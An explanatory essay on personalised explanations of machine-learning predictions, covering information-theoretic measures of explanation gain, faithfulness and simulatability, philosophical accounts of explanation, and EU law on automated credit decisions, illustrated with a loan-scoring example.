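# User-dependent explanations of machine-learning predictions

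## What is a prediction, and what counts as explaining it?

User-dependent explanation is a way of explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, which are computer programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. These methods choose what to show people partly by what they already know, so two people may receive different explanations of the same prediction. Most other methods depend only on the model and its data. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) proposed a formal measure of how much an explanation reduces a particular user's remaining uncertainty about a prediction. Understanding this measure requires a little machine-learning vocabulary and some information theory, the mathematics of how much uncertainty a message removes.

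### A loan model

A bank that wants a computer to score loan applications starts from its records of past borrowers. Each record lists measured properties of one borrower, called features, such as income, debt and the number of late payments. It also holds the outcome, called the label, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a function that turns the features into a number close to the label across all the past records. The function it finds is the trained model. When a new applicant arrives, the bank feeds that person's features into the model and gets a score, which is the prediction. In symbols, the features are x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the model is a function h, and the prediction is ŷ = h(x). The hat distinguishes the prediction from the true outcome y, which nobody knows until the loan ends.

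Explaining a prediction means explaining something about h. We can explain why an applicant got a low score even if the applicant later repays in full, and the explanation need not cover why people default.

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two causes. The function may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as with a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if the owner published it. Disclosure would fix this second kind of opacity, but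 it would do very little for an applicant whose score came from a neural network.

### Reading a model or probing it

One way to explain predictions is to build a model simple enough to read. Suppose the loan model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 1 point for each $2,000 of income and subtracts 10 points for each late payment. Someone with an income of $40,000 and three late payments scores 50 + 20 − 30 = 40, which anyone can check by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, then converts the sum into a probability.

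Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Rudin argues that models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data come as a table of meaningful features. Her example is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, that was as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, agree about tables of moderate size, but add that readable models are much less accurate when there are millions of features, as there are for text, images and sound. The data in a loan application are clearly of the kind Rudin describes.

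Lipton has a different objection, that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear formula with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions about the features), can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Readability therefore depends on size as well as type. In the user study reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people found decision trees and logistic regression easier to follow than neural networks, but the result holds for the particular models and displays they were shown.

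The alternative is to leave the model as it is and probe it from outside. Researchers call such methods post-hoc because they are applied after training. A program alters some of the applicant's features, runs the model again and records how the score changes. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, turn such records into a number for each feature. Probing can also yield a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. In Rudin's example, a refused applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. These methods work on any model, including the one that currently predicts best. But Weld and Bansal point out that the explanation comes from a simpler stand-in and so differs from what the model actually does.

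### One applicant or all of them

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, and a local explanation gives the reasons for a single output. For the 50-point model, the formula is the global explanation, while "three late payments took off 30 points" is a local one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking the bank for bias needs the general pattern, while a refused applicant wants the reasons for that refusal.

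Local explanations are easier to produce than global ones because they can leave so much out. Weld and Bansal compare them to a doctor who gives the reasons for one diagnosis without teaching the patient medicine. Mathematically, one holds most of the features at the applicant's values and describes the simpler function that remains. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), this can be done reasonably soundly even for complex models, for which a global explanation is often not feasible. But a local explanation may not hold for other people. Suppose a model takes off points for debt only when income is below $30,000. A correct local explanation for an applicant earning $60,000 would not mention debt, so it could mislead someone earning less than $30,000.

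### Counting what an explanation adds

The measure that Jung and Nardelli use goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Suppose the bank converts its scores into four grades, A to D, and each grade comes up equally often. A person who knows nothing about an applicant needs two yes-or-no questions to find the grade: is it in the top half, and is it the better of the two that are left? The uncertainty is 2 bits. Its general name is entropy, and for outcomes with probabilities p the formula is

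H(ŷ) = −Σ p log₂ p.

Four grades with probability ¼ each contribute ½ bit, for a total of 2 bits. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for k such outcomes it equals log₂ k, as Witten (2018) derives in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*. The entropy would be 1.75 bits if half the applicants got an A, a quarter a B, and an eighth each a C or a D, and zero if everyone got an A.

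Suppose a loan officer has seen the applicant's payment record, and at this bank everyone with a clean record gets A or B and everyone else gets C or D. The officer then knows which pair contains the applicant's grade, but not which of the two grades it is. Formal papers condense what the officer knows into a "user summary" u. The remaining 1 bit of uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), which is the uncertainty left once u is known, averaged over the values u can take. The reduction from 2 bits to 1 is the mutual information between the officer's knowledge and the grade.

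An explanation e comes on top of that knowledge. What it adds is the conditional mutual information,

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e).

Suppose the explanation is that the applicant has paid late. This is true, but it only repeats the half that the officer had already worked out, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the gain is 0. Now suppose the explanation is the applicant's income, which separates A from B and C from D, and that high and low incomes are equally common in both halves. This explanation removes the officer's remaining bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the applicant would gain 1 bit from either explanation.

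| Explanation shows | Gain for a person who knows nothing of the applicant | Gain for the officer who knows the payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Income | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Jung and Nardelli describe explaining as reducing the "surprise" that a prediction causes. The officer will see the grade anyway, but the bits measure how well someone with the officer's knowledge could have anticipated it, and how much better that person could have done with the explanation. They are averages over many applicants. They don't measure whether the explanation gives reasons for the grade, so a note that merely repeated the grade without explaining it would also remove the officer's last bit of uncertainty.

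### Faithfulness and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A program trained on human officers' letters could attach a well-written reason to every refusal, even if the reason played no part in the score. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for a faithful one.

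An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be false of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict well, and an explanation can describe it correctly, while the thing modelled works in some other way. For example, a faithful explanation of the bank's model may show that a short credit history lowers the score, but it doesn't establish that a short history makes anyone default.

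Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a readable copy of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the features that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes their validation as an open problem. Perfect faithfulness is also unattainable, because a completely faithful explanation would duplicate the model, as Rudin observes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

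Simulatability, as used here, is how well a person can predict a model's outputs, and it serves as a test of understanding. Lipton used the word for a property of the model itself, that someone could work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and some authors still use it that way. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in two forms. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and predict the model's output for an altered version of that input.

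In the study, 32 students made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so that any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. They worked with film reviews and a table of personal data from which a model predicted income. Of the five explanation methods tested, LIME raised accuracy on the table by 11 percentage points, from an average starting level of 71%. Another method, which shows a similar known case, raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points. The other changes, split by type of data or type of test, were too small to distinguish from chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

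Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the before-and-after comparison into a measure of faithfulness, with language models in place of the students. They divide the gain in accuracy by the room there was for improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. Across 18 language models that explained their own answers, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. One of these came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was given a dilemma where doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing the principle that it should not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

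If an explanation helps users predict a model's outputs, that is evidence that the explanation is faithful, but not proof. Suppose a loan model computes its scores from income and debt, but an explanation attributes refusals to the applicant's postcode. If poorer applicants cluster in a few postcodes, a user who believes the explanation will predict most refusals correctly, even though the model doesn't use postcodes. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. Age and criminal record correlate with race in such data, so a formula can match the scores through a feature that the tool may not use. Testing users on ordinary applicants would not expose the postcode explanation as false, but changing only the postcode on an application would, because the user would expect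 a new score and the model would return the old one.

An explanation can also fail by being faithful but unusable. The bank could print out every learned number in a neural network. The printout would be completely faithful, but no applicant could work out a score from it. Making it usable requires simplifying it, and Weld and Bansal hold that any simplification of such a network loses some faithfulness.

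## Why should an explanation depend on who receives it?

Any usable explanation of a neural network leaves out most of the calculation. The argument for choosing what to include based on who is asking starts with the idea of surprise.

People usually ask why something happened because they did not expect it, and what they expected depended on what they knew. Explaining the event means giving them a fact that would have led them to expect it. A fact they already knew can't do this, because they were surprised despite knowing it. The same statement can therefore explain a prediction to one person but not to another who already knew it.

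Suppose a bank refuses 20% of all applicants and 60% of those who have paid late. Two employees hear that it has refused a particular woman, and both are then told that she has paid late. The first knew nothing about her, so this explanation raises the chance that employee would have given to a refusal from 20% to 60%. The second had seen her payment record and already put the chance at 60%, so the explanation doesn't change that estimate, just as the payment record gave the loan officer 0 bits of information on Jung and Nardelli's measure.

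The first step of the argument is too simple, because people also want explanations of things they expected. An applicant whose friends were all refused may expect a refusal too and still have no idea what caused it. Low probability also doesn't fully account for surprise. Foster and Keane argue in *Surprise as a Metacognitive Sense of Explanatory Difficulty* that people feel surprised to the extent that they find an event hard to explain. An applicant who remembers an unpaid bill the moment the refusal arrives may hardly be surprised, even if she was confident of approval the day before. The conclusion still holds after both corrections, because what people can work out for themselves also depends on what they know.

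### Knowledge, goals and ability

Two people with the same knowledge may still need different explanations because they want to use them for different purposes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how these purposes vary by role. Doctors and loan officers mainly want to decide cases correctly. A refused applicant may care more about how the model decides and whether it made a mistake that would support an appeal. Developers look for errors so they can change the model, and auditors check whether its decisions and errors comply with the law.

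Users differ in ability as well as prior knowledge. Jung and Nardelli point out that a linear formula with a few features may be clear to someone who studied machine learning at university but a black box to someone who never studied linear algebra. Telling the second person about a feature they had overlooked wouldn't help, because they lack the training to read the formula. Isolating the effect of prior knowledge would require comparing people with the same goals and ability, such as two loan officers with the same training and job, only one of whom has read the applicant's file.

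Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, combine knowledge and goals in one measure. Their listener has some beliefs and a choice of actions, and how well each action pays off depends on how things really are. The value of an explanation is the improvement it brings:

goodness = expected payoff after hearing the explanation − expected payoff without it.

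Suppose an applicant would get the loan if she paid off her credit card, but she was planning to close an old account instead. Telling her that the card debt led to the refusal changes what she does, so the explanation has positive value. It has no value for an applicant who was already about to pay off the card, or for one who has decided to do without a loan, although the second applicant learns something and would gain bits on Jung and Nardelli's measure. Harding and colleagues also penalize long or obscure messages when a speaker chooses what to say, which is one way to account for the recipient's ability.

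Research on actual systems often mixes the effects of a recipient's purpose and knowledge. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, consider a system that recommends a dose change and explains it with scores such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that such scores suit people validating the model, while practitioners want to know why the change makes clinical sense. This difference comes partly from purpose and partly from medical knowledge. The argument draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, which were not designed to separate the two.

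### Explanations relative to what someone knows

The idea is older in philosophy. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that nobody can tell whether some sentences explain a fact by looking at the sentences alone. One also has to specify a "knowledge situation", and the explanation must make the fact more believable, in a non-trivial way, to someone in that situation. There is a complication, which is that people who ask why something happened already know that it happened, so nothing can make them more certain of it. The comparison has to go back to what they believed before they found out. In the version from his 1988 book, as Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, restate it, X explains E to a person if

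- the person is certain of E, so P(E) = 1;
- the person is unsure of X, so 0 < P(X) < 1;
- X would have made E more likely, so P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E), where P⁻ stands for the person's probabilities before learning of E.

In the bank example, the rise from 20% to 60% satisfies the third condition for the first employee. The second employee already knew about the late payments, so the explanation fails the second condition for that employee.

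Halpern and Pearl report two defects in this definition. First, it counts a falling barometer as an explanation of rain, because a falling barometer raises the probability of rain. Second, it lets a fact explain itself if something irrelevant is added. For example, "she owns a cat and the bank refused her" makes the refusal certain, so it has the highest possible explanatory power for anyone who didn't know about the cat. Measures in bits have the same defects, because they also depend only on how a fact changes the probabilities.

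Halpern and Pearl keep the dependence on knowledge and add causation. They represent what a person knows as the set of situations that the person considers possible. X then explains E to that person if four conditions hold:

1. E happened in every one of these situations.
2. X is a cause of E in every one of them where X is true.
3. No part of X meets condition 2 by itself.
4. X is true in some of the situations and false in others.

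Roughly, X is a cause of E if E would not have happened without X, possibly with some other facts held fixed. The barometer now fails condition 2, since pushing its needle up would not stop the rain.

In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and it takes both matches to burn it down. An investigator who knows that only the arsonists could have caused the fire can infer that both dropped matches. There is nothing left to explain to this investigator, because condition 4 requires an explanation to tell its recipient something new. Another investigator thinks lightning may have started the fire, and needs an explanation that names both arsonists. Naming only one would leave open the possibility that his match went out and lightning burned the forest.

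Explanations can also be partial. "She went to the Canary Islands" explains why Victoria is tanned, unless it was cloudy there and she got her tan at a salon. This explanation has a goodness of 0.9 for someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, but it is complete for someone who knows from the weather reports that it was.

Condition 4, which requires that the recipient not already know the explanation, looks too strict. Harding and colleagues describe a man called Bob who asks why a house burned down. He knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been no rain, but he knows nothing about how fires start. The best answer is that the roof was thatched, which he already knew. One could reply that Bob still learns from this answer that thatch makes houses burn. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include a piece of causal theory. In an example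 they borrow from Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about the job. But even their general definition requires the fact itself to be new to the recipient, so strictly it rules out Bob's answer.

An applicant who is refused a loan usually knows her income and debts at least as well as the bank does, so repeating them tells her nothing new. But she doesn't know how the model uses them, so telling her that her debt counted against her can explain the refusal. Any account of what users know therefore has to include what they believe about the model as well as what they know about the case.

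### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Scientific Image* that explanation depends on context. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the same sentence can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it when he could have given it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a bad one to the first. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives that the questioner has in mind the contrast class.

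The same thing happens with predictions. Suppose the bank using the 50-point loan model lends to anyone who scores at least 50. A woman who earns $40,000 and has three late payments scores 40. Her sister also has three late payments but earns $60,000, so she scores 50 and gets a loan. If the woman asks why the bank accepted her sister and not her, the answer is her income. But last year, with the same income and only two late payments, she would have scored 50. If she asks why the bank refuses her now when it would have accepted her then, the answer is the third late payment. Both answers correctly describe the same formula.

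The context also determines what kind of factor interests the questioner. After a fatal car crash, a physician explains the death and a mechanic explains the car's failure, and both explanations are scientific. Van Fraassen thinks a change of interest can even reverse the direction of an explanation. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, but in a story he tells, the shadow explains the height. A man who has killed the woman he loved builds a tower tall enough that at every sunset its shadow covers the terrace where he first declared his love.

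Most of this concerns what people want to know, so it supports fitting explanations to people's goals more directly than fitting them to people's knowledge. But what people know affects which alternatives occur to them. Weld and Bansal imagine a program that identifies a picture as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. Pointing to the colour helps someone who expected another bird, such as a chickadee, but pointing to the wings and beak is more helpful to someone who wondered why the program didn't see denim trousers. Weld and Bansal conclude that the ideal explanation differs from person to person, since the alternatives people consider can depend on their expertise.

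### What people have to know already

Chen and colleagues ask what a person can learn from an explanation, given what that person already knows. They distinguish three things the person may understand. The task boundary is the true dividing line between the classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't. The model boundary is where the model draws that line. Model error is the set of cases the model gets wrong. For an input x, f(x) is the true answer, g(x) is the model's answer, and the error z(x) is 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with human experiments, and every quantitative behavioural test of understanding they knew of related to one of the three. Simulatability tests, for example, measure understanding of the model boundary.

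People bring "task-specific intuitions" to an explanation. These include knowledge, such as where the prostate is, and beliefs that may be false, such as that older people tend not to reoffend. Two theorems describe what someone without these intuitions can learn from an explanation derived only from the model. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all derived this way.

- If the person does not see the prediction, the explanation can improve their understanding of the model boundary.
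- If the person does see the prediction, the explanation cannot improve their understanding of the true answer or of the model's error beyond what the prediction has already told them.

The first theorem holds because the explanation carries information about the model, and the model determines the prediction. Chen and colleagues prove the second using a diagram of dependencies. The input and the model determine the explanation, whatever the true answer is, so the explanation can't contain anything about the truth that the model lacks. The proof also assumes that the prediction is the best guess the model can make from the input, so a person with no view of their own can do no better than follow it.

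One illustration is an alien who understands no human language and watches a program sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the program associates that string of symbols with the sports label. But it doesn't learn what belongs under sports, so it can't tell when the program has made a mistake. A developer who can read the texts and sees the same highlighting may well spot the mistake.

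On tasks where people do not already know the answers, a person and a model together can outperform either one alone only if the person has some knowledge of the task. But someone who knows the right answer can tell from the prediction whether the model is wrong, so an explanation adds nothing about that case.

Between these extremes, people can judge whether the model uses relevant information and uses it sensibly. Someone who sees that a prediction of reoffending relies on race, for example, may suspect an error. These judgements can be wrong. A model trained to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This looks like a mistake, but people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood.

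The experiment in the same paper tests how intuitions affect people's responses to explanations. Chen and colleagues asked 242 adults in the United States to judge whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave the person's age and level of education, along with a prediction and the feature that was supposedly most important for it. The people were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations to agree or conflict with two intuitions, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. For 106 of the participants, they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B" to remove any intuitions about them.

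Participants who saw only the letters agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to rely on the model. But the design probably accounts for much of the gap. Half of the predictions contradicted the two intuitions, so anyone who held both and followed them would agree about half the time.

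Of the 136 participants who saw the real names, 70 held both intuitions. Their answers varied with the prediction and the highlighted feature:

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the intuitions | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits the intuitions | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the intuitions | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts the intuitions | Education | 22.1% |

The large drop in the lower two rows is weak evidence about explanations, because people might have rejected those predictions without any explanation. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because their predictions are the same. Changing the highlighted feature from age to education raised agreement by 7 percentage points (p = 0.017). So an explanation that fits what people believe can make them more willing to accept a prediction. The study couldn't show whether it also helps them notice errors, because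 it measured agreement and not accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorems.

The theorems describe the most that a perfectly rational person could learn about a single case, so they don't predict how much real people will learn. They show that knowledge of the task is necessary for spotting errors, but not that it is enough. They also don't apply to explanations that contain information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information, for example how often the model has been right when it relied on the same feature. Confidence scores are a borderline case because a program can compute them from the model alone, but people can use them as a warning only if they know that low scores have tended to go with mistakes.

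The theorems don't show that two people should receive different explanations. A bank could send everyone the same one, and each person would learn from it whatever their knowledge allowed. Justifying different content also requires the argument from surprise and the fact that people can take in only a little at a time.

### What European law requires

The question is also a legal one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score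 suggesting that her credit was very good.

A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

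The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let people understand which of their data went into the decision, however complicated the calculation is. The Court said the Viennese court could find it sufficient, for a credit profile, to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in general.

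Under the judgment, whether an explanation is adequate depends on its recipient, but mainly on the recipient's goals and ability to understand. People need to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can give their view of it and contest it, and the GDPR requires plain language that they can follow. The ruling does not require the company to find out what the woman already knew. The company might satisfy the ruling with a clear template, filled in with each customer's data and what would have changed the result.

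### Isn't the explanation the same for everyone?

A model calculates a score the same way whoever asks. If an explanation is a correct description of that calculation, it should be the same for everyone, and people would differ only in how well they understood it. Many philosophers have thought of explanation in roughly this way. Harding and colleagues observe that formal accounts, which define explanation through logical deduction, statistics or physical processes, have mostly treated the listener as peripheral. Páez (2009), in *Artificial explanations*, argues that Gärdenfors's account conflicts with how philosophers have historically understood explanation and with how scientists explain things.

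The objection is right that the truth is the same for everyone. In the example of the two sisters, the scores are 40 and 50 whoever is asking, and nobody's beliefs can change how much a late payment lowers a score. But the complete truth about a neural network is far too long for anyone to use, so someone has to select from it, and the calculation doesn't determine which selection is best. Van Fraassen likewise holds that science determines which factors are relevant, and the context determines which of those factors explain. He adds that an omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask why anything happened. It would have all the information needed to answer such questions, but that information alone would not be an explanation.

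Methods that give everyone the same explanation also have to select what to include. Always showing the three most influential features is a reasonable choice for people who know nothing about the case or the model, but it may be a poor one for a loan officer who has already taken those features into account.

This reply works only if the selection is made from true statements, and a definition based on belief does not guarantee that. Halpern and Pearl's four conditions refer only to situations that the person considers possible, so someone with false beliefs could have a false explanation that satisfies all of them. They say it would be easy to require that the explanation also be true, but they leave this out of the basic definition. For predictions, the missing requirement is that the explanation be faithful to the model.

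A selection of true statements can mislead. Suppose the bank tells the woman only about her late payments, because it knows that she already feels guilty about them and is unlikely to object. This accurately describes part of the formula, but she may conclude that her income had nothing to do with the refusal, when earning another $20,000 would have got her the loan. Checking each statement against the model would not reveal this problem. One would also have to ask her what she thinks it would take to qualify.

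## How can a user's knowledge be written as a summary of the input?

A program can fit an explanation to a person's knowledge only if someone first records that knowledge as data. Jung and Nardelli's user summary is a function u that takes the features x of a case and returns a single number, u(x), representing what the user makes of the case before seeing an explanation. For example, an officer's number differs from applicant to applicant, and may differ from another officer's number for the same applicant.

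The function may be deterministic, so that the same features always give the same number. It may also be random, so that the features determine only the probability p(u | x) of each number. A random summary would describe the knowledge of an officer who skims the files and sometimes misses a late payment.

Jung and Nardelli say the summary could be, for example, the output of a simpler model, such as a linear regression on the few features that the user expects to matter, or a higher-level feature, such as the spacing of the eyes in a picture of a face. In their test, a program predicts the brightness of one pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from the pixels near it, and the summary is the average brightness of those pixels. They think this is a reasonable choice for someone with experience in image processing.

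A simpler model's output is a forecast of the original model's prediction, so we can check whether it is right, but eye spacing is an observation and can't be right or wrong about what the model will predict.

Both kinds are easy to write for the bank with four grades, where the payment record separates A and B from C and D. Suppose a high income leads to the better grade in each pair.

| The user | Summary u | Uncertainty left about the grade |
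|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the applicant | 0 for everyone | 2 bits |
| Has read the payment record | 1 if clean, 0 if not | 1 bit |
| Has skimmed the record and gets it wrong one time in ten | The same, but flipped at random in 10% of cases | 1.47 bits |
| Counts good signs | 1 point for a clean record plus 1 for a high income | 0.5 bits |
| Can work out the grade | The grade, numbered 1 to 4 | 0 bits |

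The person who counts good signs uses a simpler model. The count identifies A and D, but B and C both get one point, so half the time 1 bit remains unknown.

A single number can encode several facts if each combination of facts has its own number. But Jung and Nardelli's procedure for finding explanations fits a straight line between the summary and the prediction, and that fit would lose much of the information in an arbitrary numbering.

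### What depends on what

Jung and Nardelli treat each case as a random draw and write the probabilities as

p(u, ŷ, e, x, y) = p(x, y) · p(u | x) · p(e | x) · p(ŷ | x).

Each case has features x and a true outcome y. The features separately determine the summary, the explanation and the prediction, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about any one of these from the other two. For someone who doesn't know x, the three can be closely related. For example, a summary helps to predict the grade because both depend on the payment record.

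If the summary, explanation and prediction are all fixed functions of x, the independence assumption holds automatically, because each has only one possible value once x is known. It matters when one of them is random. For example, an officer who skims files may misread the payment record on some days. The bank can show the payment record to all such officers, but it can't show it only on the days when they misread it, because the explanation depends on the features and not on what the officer saw. Likewise, if the model breaks ties by drawing lots, the explanation can't depend on the result of the draw.

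The formula also can't represent knowledge that goes beyond the features. For example, an officer may have heard that the applicant has just lost her job, which affects whether she will repay even if the bank's data don't show it. This omission doesn't harm the measure, because the model can't use a fact outside x. The news helps the officer predict the grade only as far as it is evidence about the features, such as a low income. The omission matters more when people want to know whether the prediction is true.

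*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a test for private knowledge. The test compares the best decisions anyone could make from the model's features alone with the best they could make if they also had a record of what people decided. If adding the record makes better decisions possible, people knew something that the features did not contain.

Finally, the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the user's function u stays the same throughout. Real users, however, learn from the explanations they read. An officer who has read ten explanations that mention late payments will have different expectations about the eleventh applicant, so someone would have to measure the summary again.

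### User signals and user profiles

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the summary with a user signal, an extra feature of each case that the user supplies either deliberately or just by reacting. Their suggestions include survey answers, keywords the user associates with hate speech, facial expressions, and EEG recordings of brain activity made while the user looks at an image. They allow any joint distribution p(x, y, u), so the signal need not depend on the features x alone. They use the signals to train models whose predictions the user can anticipate, and need them only for the training cases.

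Jung and Nardelli propose EEG recordings as a user signal, but in both of their experiments they compute the signal instead of measuring it from a person. In one, a model predicts the day's highest temperature at Nuuksio in Finland from the lowest, and the user signal is the true highest temperature plus noise. This simulated user roughly knows the answer that the model has to predict, so the signal isn't a function of the model's input. In the other, a model looks for hateful or offensive tweets, and the signal is 1 if a tweet contains any of the five most frequent words in the tweets that human raters had judged inappropriate. A program can compute this signal from the text, so it is also a user summary in Jung and Nardelli's sense.

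Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, returns to functions of the input but lets them pick out different features for different inputs. Karner calls the function a user profile and its value for one case a user summary, which is now a list of numbers. It typically contains the values of the features that the user thinks matter for that case, with the rest hidden. Someone looking at pictures of animals might mark the part of each picture that seems decisive. A loan officer might point to late payments for one applicant and to debt for the next. Jung and Nardelli's definition allows this, since a function can treat different inputs differently, but their worked examples treat every case the same way.

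Karner keeps the independence assumption and uses it to divide up the information that the input carries about the prediction:

I(x; ŷ) = I(u; ŷ) + I(e; ŷ | u) + the rest.

The first term on the right is what the user already knows, and the second is what the explanation adds. In the four-grade bank, an officer who has read the payment record and then learns the income gets 1 bit from each, which together make up the 2-bit total.

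Like Zhang and colleagues, Karner tests the idea on simulated users. The models add up 16 weighted features, and the six profiles each reveal two, four or eight of them:

- two profiles always choose the same features, either those with the largest weights or those with the smallest;
- one chooses at random;
- three choose afresh for each case, by the size of the feature's value, by its value times its weight, or by calculating the most informative set.

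A completely uninformed user would have the same summary for every case. Karner describes the random profile as completely uninformed, which is too strong, because a user with this profile still sees the values of the chosen features, and the measure counts everything those values imply. If the 16 features were independent and contributed equally, eight random ones would account for half the variance of the output.

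A user's choice of features can also reveal her forecast, even before anyone looks at the features' values. For example, an officer might point to late payments when she expects a refusal and to income when she expects an approval. Karner assumes that users don't do this, and leaves open how it would affect the explanations if real users did.

### Knowing the facts but not the rule

If a refused applicant's summary u includes everything she knows about her own case, it contains the whole of x. Since the prediction is a function of x, the remaining uncertainty H(ŷ | u) is then zero, and no explanation can reduce it. She counts as fully informed even though she may have no idea how the bank calculates its scores.

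Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions. An explanation computed from the features and the prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both and draws every valid conclusion from the available information. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help must therefore assume that people don't extract everything the features contain. Guo and colleagues think explanations can help by making it easier for people to use information they already have.

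The applicant's knowledge could instead be written as a summary that is the same for everyone, since she can't predict anything from her data. But that would imply she doesn't know her own income, and the most informative explanation might then be to tell her what it is. Neither summary describes her knowledge accurately, because she knows the facts of her case but not the rule that turns them into a prediction.

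*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a framework that keeps the two apart. The person receiving the explanation has a model M of how the system behaves and beliefs B about the situation. An event T needs explaining if M and B together don't account for it. An explanation X succeeds if

M, B + X ⊨ T,

where ⊨ means that what is on the left accounts for what is on the right. An officer who knows the bank's rule but hasn't opened the file has the right M and is missing a fact from B. The applicant has the facts and is missing the rule. The formula fits the officer better, because it adds X only to the beliefs about the situation. To cover the applicant, X would have to be able to change M as well.

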